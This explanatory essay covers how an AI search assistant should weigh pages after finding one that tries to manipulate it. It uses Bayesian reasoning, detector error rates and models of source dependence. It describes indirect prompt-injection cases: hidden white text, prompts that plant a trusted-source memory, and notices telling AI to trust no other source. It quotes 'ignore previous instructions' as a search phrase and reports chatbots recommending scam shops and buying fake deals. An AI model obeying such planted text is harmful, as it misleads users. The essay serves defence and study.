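# How Far an AI Assistant's Distrust of a Manipulative Source Should Spread

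## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that fetches documents and bases its answer on them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity work this way when they search the web, and many companies use similar assistants to search their own contracts, emails and manuals. Anyone can publish a web page, so some of what these assistants fetch comes from people who want to steer the answer. A manipulation attempt is content meant to change the assistant's output other than by giving it evidence, such as hidden instructions or planted false reports.

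Once an assistant has found that a page is trying to manipulate it, deciding how much to trust that page is easier than deciding how much to trust the other pages from the same search, such as a second site with the same owner, a blog with the same figures, or a newspaper that quoted the page. Some of these now deserve less trust, and others deserve as much as before. The assistant has to work out from the evidence which ones deserve less, and how much less. Most of the tools for this are older than language models and come from probability theory and the study of witnesses who may be lying or may have talked to each other. For an assistant, distrusting a page need only mean giving it less weight in the answer.

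### How a page reaches the model

The assistant's software first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine, or an index of stored documents, returns a ranked list of results. A program then downloads the top few, extracts their text and adds it to the model's input, alongside the user's question and the developer's instructions. The model writes its answer from all of this, usually with citations.

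A manipulator can target any of these steps. Ranking matters because a page that no assistant retrieves has no effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented. In both, the attackers first raised their pages in the search results, then used text hidden from human visitors to steer the AI agents that visited.

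Such text gets through at the stripping step because a text extractor keeps the words in a page's code and ignores the styling. White words on a white background, or words in a box one pixel wide, come out looking like any other sentence. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes putting up a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, including one to tell the user that a £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped two of the instructions, one in a code comment and the other in an image's alternative text. The other four came through as ordinary page text, though a human visitor could have seen only one of them.

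*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the underlying weakness to the mixing of developers' instructions and strangers' text in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. Attempts to exploit this weakness are called indirect prompt injection, and they mostly fail. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was included. So the assistant has usually ignored the planted instructions but still has the page, along with new information about whoever wrote it.

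### Attempts on record

Several attempts from 2026 directly targeted the assistant's ranking of sources. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. The prompts came in through the user's click rather than a search, but the companies meant them to bias later answers in their favour.

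Khodayari and colleagues found a blunter version on the open web. On one host, 540 pages carried a notice that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and that an AI system "should not trust any other source". *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a phishing site that posed as a well-known betting platform. Its operators had put a visible line in the footer, where people seldom look, recommending the site as the only trusted source.

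Document stores have the same problem. In July 2026 a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion containing tiny white text that instructed any AI system to make its output agree with the filing. The judge noticed the odd white space by eye, according to eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026). The trick could not have worked because the court uses no AI to process documents, 404 Media reported. Two months earlier, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, had fined two lawyers over a hidden command in a petition. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes the ruling as the country's first public precedent of its kind. The court's own AI system detected the command, according to Marques's *Prompt injection*.

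### Seven pages about a water filter

Take a user who asks an assistant whether water filter X removes more lead than filter Y. The assistant retrieves seven pages:

- A, a review site with a table of test results that puts X ahead, and with hidden text telling AI systems to recommend X
- B, a second site with the same owner as A
- C, a blog that copies A's test table
- D, a forum thread in which a stranger linked to A
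- E, a newspaper article that quotes A
- F, the page of X's maker
- G, an independent laboratory's report on the two filters

The assistant finds the hidden text on A. Pages B to E each have a tie to A. A tie is any connection between two sources, such as a common owner, copying, a link or a shared platform. These ties vary widely. One person runs both A and B and could have planted text on either. The stranger on the forum may never have had contact with A's owner. The maker of X stands to gain from the trick and so might have paid for it, but the seven pages don't show who did. A could also belong to a larger network of coordinated sites. The laboratory has no visible connection to A except that both appeared in the same search.

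### Credence, odds and copied evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.75 is the same thing as odds of 3 to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

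P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

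Suppose the user starts with no idea which filter is better, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that nobody has noticed the hidden text yet, and that review sites like A favour the better filter 75% of the time. A's verdict for X then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and credence that X is better rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Blog C then publishes the same table, which its author copied from A. Once A had published a table with X ahead, C was going to show X ahead whether or not X was the better filter. C's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the credence should stay at 0.75. If C's author had tested the filters separately, and just as well, C's table would have multiplied the odds by another factor of 3, giving odds of 9 to 1 and a credence of 0.9.

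Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, which means that if you already know the truth, learning one report doesn't help you predict the other. Two careful laboratories will usually agree because both are measuring the same filters, and this doesn't violate the condition. Copying or a shared owner can violate it by making the reports agree for some other reason.

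### Where the starting odds come from

Bayes' rule requires starting odds. The hypothesis here is that a site is a manipulative source, meaning that its operator deliberately makes manipulation attempts. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is the share of comparable sources that are manipulative.

Only a tiny share of websites carry instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages from 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found matches on 999 hosts. After checking these manually, they found that 285 carried a real instruction to AI systems, or about one in 87,000 of the hosts searched. The other matches came from sources such as tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

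Among hosts with no real injection, 714 had a match anyway, or roughly one in 35,000. If we generously assume that the phrase list caught every real injection, then by Bayes' rule a match multiplies the odds of a real injection by about 35,000. This likelihood ratio is far larger than any a review site could offer about filters, but the starting odds were so low that a match only raises them to 285 to 714, a credence of 0.29. Google had the same problem in its 2026 sweep of Common Crawl, where most of the first-pass detections were harmless pages discussing injection. Unit 42 opens its report with a directive asking AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces, and a crude detector could easily flag it.

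One host in 87,000 is the wrong base rate for site A. On 106 of the 285 hosts, someone other than the operator had supplied the text, for example in a comment or a job posting, so manipulative operators are rarer than affected hosts. But a phrase search misses attempts that use other wording, and a search for water filters returns sites with something to sell, near the top of a ranking that people work hard to climb. The base rate among those sites is very probably higher, though a crawl of the whole web gives little idea how much higher.

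### Honesty, independence and the claim itself

The discovery of hidden text on page A causes three different losses of credibility, which affect different pages. Concluding that A has lost credibility and that its neighbours have lost some too treats these three losses as one.

An assistant can lose trust in a source's honesty, meaning its credence that the source's operator is not trying to mislead. It loses this trust in A and, to some degree, in B, because the same person owns both. It need not lose any in C, since the blogger may have copied the table in good faith. Honesty differs from reliability, which is how closely a source's reports match the truth on a given subject. An honest blogger with a cheap test kit can be unreliable about lead, while a dishonest shop may still give accurate delivery times.

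A source can stop counting as independent evidence. Blog C doesn't count as independent evidence for the table, and wouldn't even if A were completely honest. Newspaper article E doesn't count for the passage that quotes A, but it still counts for anything its reporter found out separately.

The assistant can also lose belief in the claim itself, here that X removes more lead than Y. How strongly it should believe the claim depends on all the evidence together, not on any one page. If A's table is worthless, its factor of 3 becomes a factor of 1 and the credence returns from 0.75 to 0.5. Cheating by the person recommending X should lower the credence below 0.5 only if there is reason to think that worse filters attract more cheating. That may well be true, but it is a separate piece of evidence. If the laboratory also found X better, the claim can still be well supported.

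The Connecticut judge kept these things separate. The plaintiff had continued hiding messages in new filings after the court ordered him to explain the first ones, which the judge called "stunning", and the judge probably had little trust left in his candour. Yet the court chose what it called "the narrowest sanction it can devise", as eDiscovery Today reports. The plaintiff lost the right to file electronically and must bring his pleadings to the clerk's office on paper. This prevents him from submitting hidden text while still letting him argue his case.

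### Too little distrust and too much

An assistant distrusts too narrowly if it drops A and changes nothing else. Suppose B, C and E all favour X, but none of the people behind them did any testing. If the assistant treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, it reaches odds of 27 to 1, a credence of 0.96, despite having no evidence. The user then confidently buys X and may drink more lead than they would have with Y.

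Recent shopping tests give an idea of the harm from misplaced trust, though they cover bad sources themselves and not the pages around them. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Models differed more in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), which describes 6,156 shopping runs with nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs overall, but Claude Opus never did.

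The opposite error is to distrust too widely, for instance by discarding every page that mentions A or favours X. Much of this is guilt by association, which means lowering trust in a source because of a tie that gives no evidence about it, or by more than the tie warrants. This error deprives the user of good documents, and in the filter case it could remove G, the most important one. Suppose the laboratory behind G identifies the better filter nine times out of ten. Its report alone would raise the user's probability that X is better from 0.5 to 0.9 if it favoured X, or lower it to 0.1 if it favoured Y. An assistant that discards G leaves the user at 0.5, with a vague warning about unreliable sources and no idea which filter to buy.

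An assistant can make both errors in a single answer, so being more suspicious of every source would not fix the problem. The assistant might keep the copied table because the blogger seems honest, and drop the laboratory's report because it came up in the same search as A.

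## What a detected attempt shows about the source that made it

In the filter example, page A carried hidden text, and A's owner had put it there. An assistant seldom knows both of these things at the start. Usually it has an alarm from a detector, a program that classifies text as containing an injected instruction or not. Detectors can flag harmless text and miss real injections, so the assistant needs to work out how much to distrust A before it extends any distrust to B, C or E.

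### From an alarm to a credence

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a pipeline that screens text before an AI agent stores it in memory. The pipeline flagged 83.2% of injected texts (its recall) and 1.5% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), so it was about 55 times more likely to flag an injected text than a harmless one.

Suppose that 5% of the review sites in a search like the user's are manipulative. Assume also, for now, that every real attempt is the work of the site's own operator. Then:

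P(A is manipulative given the alarm) = (0.832 × 0.05) / (0.832 × 0.05 + 0.015 × 0.95) ≈ 0.74

Of 10,000 such sites, 500 would be manipulative, and the detector would flag 416 of those along with about 143 of the 9,500 honest ones. At a base rate of 1%, it would flag 83 manipulative sites and about 149 honest ones, so even with a detector this good, the credence that a flagged site is manipulative would be only 0.36. At the rate for the web at large, one host in 87,000, about one flag in 1,600 would be correct.

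The ratio of 55 is itself uncertain because the two error rates come from different sets of text. Karunanidhi measured recall on 250 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The false-alarm rate comes from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. Neither set consists of web search results. NotInject is deliberately hard, which suggests that an ordinary sentence would set off fewer false alarms, but a web page has hundreds of sentences, and the detector could misfire on any of them. The false-alarm rate of 1.5% is also based on only five misclassified sentences. The usual 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.5% to 3.4%, and at a base rate of 5%, this alone moves the resulting probability between 0.90 and 0.56.

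Using the wrong test set can cause a far larger error than that. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose developers first measured false alarms on sessions that an attacker had already poisoned. They then tried it on 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, in which the agent's job was to look up context in its memory and email the team. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which the lookup was optional and 57.6% of those in which it was mandatory. It reacted to any agent that consulted its memory before sending an email, which was the agent's job. With a false-alarm rate of 24.7% and the same recall of 0.832, the credence that A is manipulative would be 0.15 instead of 0.74.

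A detector's failure to flag a page is evidence too, but only about the kind of attempt that it can detect. If Karunanidhi's pipeline passes a page, the odds that the page contains hidden instructions fall by a factor of about six. The odds that it contains planted falsehoods hardly change, because the pipeline flagged none of 360 plainly worded false statements.

### Who put the text there

Even if the assistant confirms that the flagged passage tells AI systems to recommend X, it can't assume that A's owner wrote the passage. Someone else may have put it there, and an owner who did write it may not have meant to deceive shoppers.

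| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What it shows about A's operator |
|---|---|---|
| The owner planted it | Text in the site's own template, hidden from visitors, pushing a product the owner earns from | Dishonesty, at least about that product |
| Someone hacked the page | Text on a few pages, missing from older copies, often pushing something foreign to the site | Poor security |
| A visitor posted it | Text inside a comment or a customer review | Weak moderation |
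| The owner copied it unawares | The same text in an older page elsewhere, inside a copied passage | Carelessness |
| The page discusses an attack | Visible text, in quotation marks or a code block, with commentary around it | Nothing bad |
| The owner wants to keep AI systems out | A ban on training, or an order to output random numbers | A dislike of scrapers |

The last explanation is common. Khodayari and colleagues classified the purpose of the injections they found in a collection of 2,042 hosts. Prompts meant to protect data appeared on 1,795 hosts, and prompts promoting content or a product appeared on 35. Two internet-scanning services supplied most of the hosts, so these shares are weak evidence of what a search for water filters returns. Still, a newspaper that tells AI crawlers to return random numbers would be flagged just as site A is, and that instruction doesn't make its reporting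 any worse.

In Common Crawl, injections in visitors' comments made up under 2% of the total but appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts. Counting injections instead of hosts therefore greatly understates how common this innocent explanation is.

Details of the page can then shift the odds. Operators had supplied the text on 179 of those 285 hosts, so the starting odds that A's operator is responsible are 179 to 106, a credence of 0.63. Suppose the hidden text is in the template that A uses for every page, and that operators put their text there 60% of the time and outsiders 10% of the time (both percentages are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to about 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91. Whatever the exact percentages, text in the template clearly points toward the operator, because a commenter can't edit the template. A hacker can, but a hacker would more often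 send shoppers to his own site than promote a filter that A already ranks first.

Most of this evidence is in the page's code, which the text extractor discards. Khodayari and colleagues kept the 1,000 characters around each match and the page element containing it, and opened representative pages in a browser to settle doubtful cases. An assistant needs similar context to blame the right person. If it has only the extracted text, its credence that the owner is responsible should stay close to 0.63.

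### Deceit or honest mistake

The content of a page is also evidence about its author's honesty, though people handle this evidence badly. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) asked 180 people in the UK to investigate whether a suspect was the mob's hitman. The initial chance that the suspect was the hitman was 10%. Two police inspectors reported on the question. If honest, each was right 95% of the time, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, knew the truth and always lied about it.

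If both inspectors say that the suspect is not the hitman, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they are corrupt from 10% to about 1%. Honest inspectors would very probably say this, because the suspect is probably innocent, while corrupt ones would say it only if he were guilty. If both say that he is the hitman, the probability of corruption instead rises from 10% to 52%, because honest inspectors would be unlikely to say this, while corrupt ones would say it if he were innocent. If the two disagree, corruption is impossible, because two people who always lie about the same fact must agree.

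Participants raised their estimates of corruption in the case where they should have lowered them, and raised them too little where a rise was correct. When the inspectors disagreed, the average estimate was 25%, although the right answer was zero. Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to neglect of base rates and a failure to follow the logic of the set-up.

Participants did better after a forensic expert and then an eyewitness, both independent of the inspectors, gave their reports. Between 56% and 77% correctly said whether the probability of corruption had just gone up, gone down or stayed the same, compared with 30% or fewer in the same groups before. Their numerical estimates were often still far from correct. For the water filters, this is a reason to read G, the laboratory's report, before reaching a conclusion about A's owner.

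Unlike the experiment's corrupt inspectors, who always lie, the owner of a review site has no reason to lie every time. He wants to sell X, so he will praise it whether or not it is the better filter.

### A source that either knows or guesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in 2003 that fits such an owner well. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer. A reliable source confirms a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. A randomizer confirms it with probability a, whether or not it is true. The listener isn't told which kind of source is speaking.

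Let h be the listener's credence in the claim before the report, and r the credence that the source is reliable. If the claim is true, a confirmation can come from a reliable source, with probability r, or from a randomizer that happens to confirm, with probability (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only the randomizer can produce it. Bayes' rule then gives both new credences:

belief in the claim = h[r + (1 − r)a] / {h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a}

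reliability of the source = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Take a user who thinks that X is probably the worse filter, so h = 0.3, and who is undecided about A, so r = 0.5. Site A then reports that X is better. The result depends on whether an unreliable site would be tossing a coin (a = 0.5) or would promote X nine times out of ten regardless of the truth (a = 0.9):

| | Before the report | After, if a = 0.5 | After, if a = 0.9 |
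|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that X is better | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.475 |
| Reliability of A | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

One report can make a claim more credible and its source less so. The user expected X to lose, so a verdict for X is some evidence that X is good and also some evidence that A doesn't know what it is talking about. A little algebra shows that trust in the source rises only if h is greater than a, meaning that the claim was more probable beforehand than a confirmation from a randomizer. A promoter with a = 0.9 therefore gains trust only by confirming claims that the listener was already more than 90% sure of.

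The parameter a matters even more when the promoter says something unwelcome. If A reported that X is the worse filter, belief in X would fall from 0.3 to 0.125 with a = 0.5, and to 0.04 with a = 0.9. A promoter has a reason to praise his product whatever its quality, so criticism from him is hard to explain unless it is true.

When a equals 1, the unreliable source confirms everything. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) calls such a source a yes-man and compares it to a short-circuited device with a constant output. If the listener knows that the source is a yes-man, its report has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the listener's belief stays at h.

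The model is crude, since real review sites are neither perfect nor random. Its defenders reply that r describes what the listener knows, not how the site works, so a middling r can represent a middling source. For instance, when h, r and a are all 0.5, A's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as for a site that picks the better filter 75% of the time. This equivalence fails once the same source reports repeatedly on the same claim. A perfectly reliable source never contradicts itself, so in the model a single reversal proves that the source is a randomizer and makes all its reports on that claim worthless as evidence, which is far too harsh on a site that corrected a mistake.

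### A source that may be lying

In Erik Olsson's model, the listener holds a distribution over x, the probability that the source reports the truth. At x = 1 the source is always truthful, at 0.5 its reports are noise, and at 0 it is a systematic liar. Sources below 0.5 are anti-reliable, meaning that they report falsehoods more often than truths. A listener who knows that a source is anti-reliable should take what it says as evidence of the opposite.

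Only the average of the distribution, M, matters for the claim. After a confirmation:

belief in the claim = Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

The distribution also shifts. The listener multiplies the weight on each x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), the probability that a source of that reliability would confirm the claim, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If h = 0.3 and the distribution is mildly trusting, with M = 2/3 and weights that rise in a straight line from x = 0 to x = 1, the report raises belief to 0.46 and lowers M to 0.62, much as before. With M = 1/3, however, belief falls from 0.3 to 0.18, which can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model. With M = 0.5 the report has no effect on belief, so a listener who starts out neutral about a source can't learn anything about the claim from it.

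Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether the richer model does better. Each artificial listener received ten reports from one source and updated its belief and its trust after every report. The simulations covered 21 levels of true reliability, from perfect liar to perfect witness, and 21 base rates for the claim, with 1,000 runs for each of the 441 combinations. For comparison, they included a listener that never changed its initial trust of 0.66.

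The listeners that kept revising their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that never did. None of them handled liars well, although Olsson's model can represent liars. A listener that starts out trusting finds ten consistent lies as convincing as ten consistent truths, so it becomes confident that the lies are true and that their source is reliable.

Telling the listeners the true base rate of the claim helped somewhat. Olsson's listener then estimated the source's reliability more closely, though mainly when the base rate was near 0 or 1 and the listener practically knew the answer beforehand. Its beliefs became only a little more accurate overall. For highly reliable sources and extreme base rates, they became less accurate than those of the listener with fixed trust, because it relied too heavily on its expectations and largely ignored the reports.

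### Order effects and bootstrapping

Updating step by step also makes the result depend on the order of the reports, which it shouldn't. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with h, r and a all at 0.5, a listener might hear a source confirm a claim twice and deny it once. If the listener carries its new belief and its new trust forward after each report, its belief ends at 0.69 when the denial comes last and 0.67 when it comes first. Both results are wrong, because in this model a source that contradicts itself must be a randomizer, so belief should return to 0.5.

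The error arises because belief in the claim and trust in the source become correlated. After one confirmation, the source is reliable in the same possible worlds where the claim is true, and separate numbers for belief and trust can't represent that. The remedy is to go back to the original credences and judge all the reports together. For an assistant, this means not keeping a running trust score for A as it works through the search results.

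Merdes and colleagues are not satisfied with this remedy either. They argue that if everything depends on the original credences, the listener never really learns how reliable its source is, because it doesn't use its updated trust to judge later reports. This seems too strong. In the example, the conflict between the reports brings belief back to 0.5, so the earlier reports do affect how much the later ones count.

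Their other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a listener with no outside check judges a source using beliefs that came partly from that source. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves it. An assistant has the same problem if it trusts pages because they agree with what it already believes, and then believes more firmly because trusted pages agree.

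Hidden text partly solves this problem, because it is evidence about A's owner that doesn't depend on which filter is better. The assistant can lower r without having any opinion about water filters. But the hidden text doesn't show how A's verdicts relate to the truth. To learn that, the assistant needs a track record, such as earlier reviews on A that it can compare with laboratory results.

An experiment with human subjects gives an idea of how useful such a check is. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether a blue or a green policy was better from the endorsements of fictional news stations, each with a panel of five experts. Each expert backed the better policy 75% of the time at the helpful station, 50% at the random one and 25% at the lying one. At the biased station, each expert backed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and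 50% of the time when green was better.

On average, the 123 participants who learned the right answer after every round believed the helpful station, gave the random one little weight and reversed what the lying one reported. Another 111 participants got only the verdict of a second, fallible panel. They did worse than chance in the first half of their rounds with the lying station, and by the end most had learned, at best, to ignore it.

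Participants found bias the hardest thing to learn. If three of the five experts at the helpful station back blue, the odds favour blue by 3 to 1. The same result from the biased station favours green by about 4 to 1, because a panel biased towards blue should have given it more than three votes if blue were better. Participants with full feedback were on average close to undecided in this case, and those with the fallible panel showed no sign of noticing the bias. This is a problem because a site that earns money from X resembles the biased station much more than the lying one.

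### Distrust is not disbelief

Once the assistant is convinced that A is a promoter, it might set r at 0.05 and a at 0.9. A's verdict for X then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which moves a user who started at 0.5 to 0.51. The verdict is now almost no evidence for X, but it still isn't evidence for Y.

To treat the attempt as evidence for filter Y, the assistant would need reason to think that source A is anti-reliable. A's owner would have to find out which filter is better and then recommend the other one. Haenni and Hartmann point out that a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so this is a demanding assumption. Someone who wants to sell filter X doesn't need to know which filter is better, let alone deliberately recommend the worse one. Reversing a recommendation also identifies the better option only when there are two. If a source that is always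 wrong names one of seven filters as the best, the listener can rule out that one but still has six to choose from.

People nevertheless readily go from distrusting a source to disbelieving what it says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with new participants, the changes were 2.2 points up and 1.7 down.

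Participants found a claim less convincing when it came from a dubious person than when it had no source. For most claims this is a mistake. Advice to drink plenty of fluids for a cough is no worse when it comes from a drug addict. This doesn't show that language models make the same mistake, but they learn from text written by people who do.

The assistant is rarely certain that A is a promoter, but it can average over the possibilities. Suppose that a manipulative A has r = 0.05 and a = 0.9, while an honest A has 0.5 for both. If the assistant's credence that A is manipulative is 0.74, averaging gives A's verdict a likelihood ratio of 1.24, and a user who started at 0.5 ends at 0.55. With a credence of 0.36, the ratio is 1.72 and the user ends at 0.63. Without any alarm, the user would have ended at 0.75. A doubtful alarm therefore removes only part of A's influence, and the assistant doesn't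 need a threshold beyond which it ignores A's verdict.

### When cheating counts against the product

A manipulation attempt is evidence against the claim it promotes only if people have more reason to cheat for false claims than for true ones, and so do it more often. Suppose that sites promoting the worse of two filters plant hidden text in 6% of cases and sites promoting the better one in 4%. Hidden text in favour of X then has a likelihood ratio of 4/6 for the claim that X is better, and lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.4. Haenni and Hartmann's catalogue includes an extreme version, a source that always confirms a false claim and confirms a true one only at random. Its confirmation of a claim lowers belief in that claim, although it never tries to mislead about the true ones.

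Worse products plausibly attract more cheating, but the effect is probably small. A maker whose filter wins in laboratory tests can publish the results, and has more to lose if someone finds the hidden text. But hidden text costs almost nothing, so sellers of good products may well use it too, and the companies that Microsoft caught planting prompts were ordinary businesses. A site that lives on commissions will push whichever filter pays best, however well it removes lead. If nearly everyone cheats, or if people cheat for reasons unrelated to quality, the ratio is close to 1.

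The wording of the planted text can make the evidence stronger. Any seller might write "Recommend X", but an instruction to ignore laboratory reports on X would suggest that the owner has seen those reports and didn't like them. Even then, reading the reports is a much better way to judge X than guessing from the owner's behaviour.

### Honesty, expertise and motive

Hidden text is evidence mainly about a source's honesty, not its ability to give accurate information. A's owner may run an excellent test bench. His table could even be correct, and he may have added the hidden text only in case an assistant didn't read the table.

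The two failings need different checks. An honest but inexpert source often makes haphazard errors, and agreement with other independent amateurs can make up for them. When a source is expert but dishonest, its errors all favour the same product, so more reports from the same owner don't help, but evidence he couldn't easily have faked does. Merdes and colleagues distinguish testifying to a claim from passing on evidence for it, as when a doctor reads out a lab result. If A's table cites a numbered certificate from a named laboratory, the assistant can look up the certificate and no longer has to rely on A's honesty for that figure.

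Sources also tend to lie where they have a motive. Suppose page A says that filter X fits a standard half-inch pipe. The owner gains nothing by lying about this, since customers would return a filter that didn't fit. The assistant can keep a separate r for each subject. The discovery might lower A's r on lead removal from 0.5 to 0.05. It might also lower A's r on pipe sizes, from 0.95 to 0.85, because someone who cheats in one place may be careless in others. With a at 0.5 throughout, A's statement about the pipe would still raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.93, compared with 0.98 before the discovery.

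The better the assistant knows the source's motive, the more narrowly it can confine its distrust. Prices, stock levels and customer ratings all help to sell a filter, even though they look like neutral facts. If someone generated site A quickly to collect commissions, nobody measured the pipe either, and the assistant should lower r for the pipe size almost as far as for the lead, even though the owner had no reason to lie about the pipe size.

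## How sources are related, and how to tell

After an assistant lowers its trust in A's owner, it still has to judge six other pages. Different kinds of ties to A imply different things about a page's honesty and independence.

| Tie | What it suggests about honesty | What it suggests about independence | What reveals it | Filter example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common owner | A lot, since one person controls both pages | Both may carry one person's opinion | Registration records, advertising accounts, company filings | B |
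| Common background or method | Almost nothing | Both may make the same mistakes | Authors' training, a named test standard | G, if the laboratory follows the same test standard as A |
| Shared evidence | Almost nothing | Both are wrong if the evidence is wrong | Citations, identical figures | C and E, which both rely on A's table |
| Copying | Little, unless one operator runs both | The copied part adds nothing | Shared errors, odd wording, dates | C |
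| Link or quotation | Little, and only about whoever chose to link | Only the quoted part depends on the other page | The page itself | D and E |
| Shared platform | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Web address, hosting company | C, if the blog uses A's hosting company |
| Similar opinion or style | Little, unless the likeness is rare | Little | Comparison of the texts | F, which also favours X |

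Common ownership matters most for judging a source's honesty, but owners can hide it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred "reports" without bylines in nine days. According to the researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The pace of publication might make an assistant suspicious, but it could learn who paid only from the contracts.

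### Same evidence, same background, or a conversation

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of dependence that can make sources' reports agree. The sources may have used the same evidence, conferred with each other, or come from a shared background, such as the same training. The agreement can look the same in all three cases, but the right correction differs.

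In their example of shared evidence, two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a storm. You start out 50% confident that a storm is coming. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the friends sometimes garble them (the figures imply that each relays a forecast correctly 80% of the time). Alex's prediction raises your confidence to 68%. Jessie's prediction then raises it to 82% if she heard a different forecast, but only to 76% if both heard the same one.

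Jessie's report still adds something in the second case because it reduces the chance that Alex misheard. Blog C doesn't help even in this way, because the assistant can read A's table itself. If A had gone offline, C and E together would be good evidence of what the table had contained, but not that the table was right.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of chatbots on events that only Kremlin-aligned sites had reported. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the Defence Ministry. It recognised that several articles amounted to one statement. Some of Mistral Large's eight answers to the same question presented the capture as fact.

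When a reviewer has conferred with a source, their agreement with it is weaker evidence, but their disagreement can keep its full weight. Suppose a reviewer reads A's table and then copies its verdict 80% of the time, and otherwise runs a test that picks the better filter 75% of the time. If the reviewer agrees with A that X is better, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 1.1. If the reviewer disagrees, the report can't be a copy, so it favours Y by 3 to 1, as much as an independent test would. An assistant that discounts everyone who has read A would therefore discount the reports that disagree with A, which are the more informative ones.

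Sources usually share a background for innocent reasons, but it can still lead them to make the same mistake. Two laboratories that follow the same standard, for example, may both test with soft water and miss a filter that fails in hard water. A shared background can also be an advantage. Pilditch and colleagues cite a result of Bovens and Hartmann, whose model of sources that know or guess came up earlier, that two positive readings from one instrument can support a claim better than one positive reading from each of two instruments. Repeated agreement suggests that the instrument isn't producing noise, and if that was seriously in doubt, ruling it out can strengthen the claim more than adding a second instrument would.

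People seem to know that independence matters but make little use of it. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. After one expert's report, participants could choose between a second expert who had read that report and one who had not. Most preferred the one who had not, except when the experts came from different companies and looked at different evidence. Yet the reports from these two second experts changed participants' beliefs about equally. The design may be partly responsible, since everyone saw both reports and had to imagine not having seen one of them.

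### When the dependence is out of sight

Bayesian networks are the usual tool for calculations like the one about the storm. Each is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact directly affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities, which a program uses to work out how an observation changes the probabilities of the other facts. Pilditch and colleagues argue that this tool fails when the sources talk to each other without the listener seeing it.

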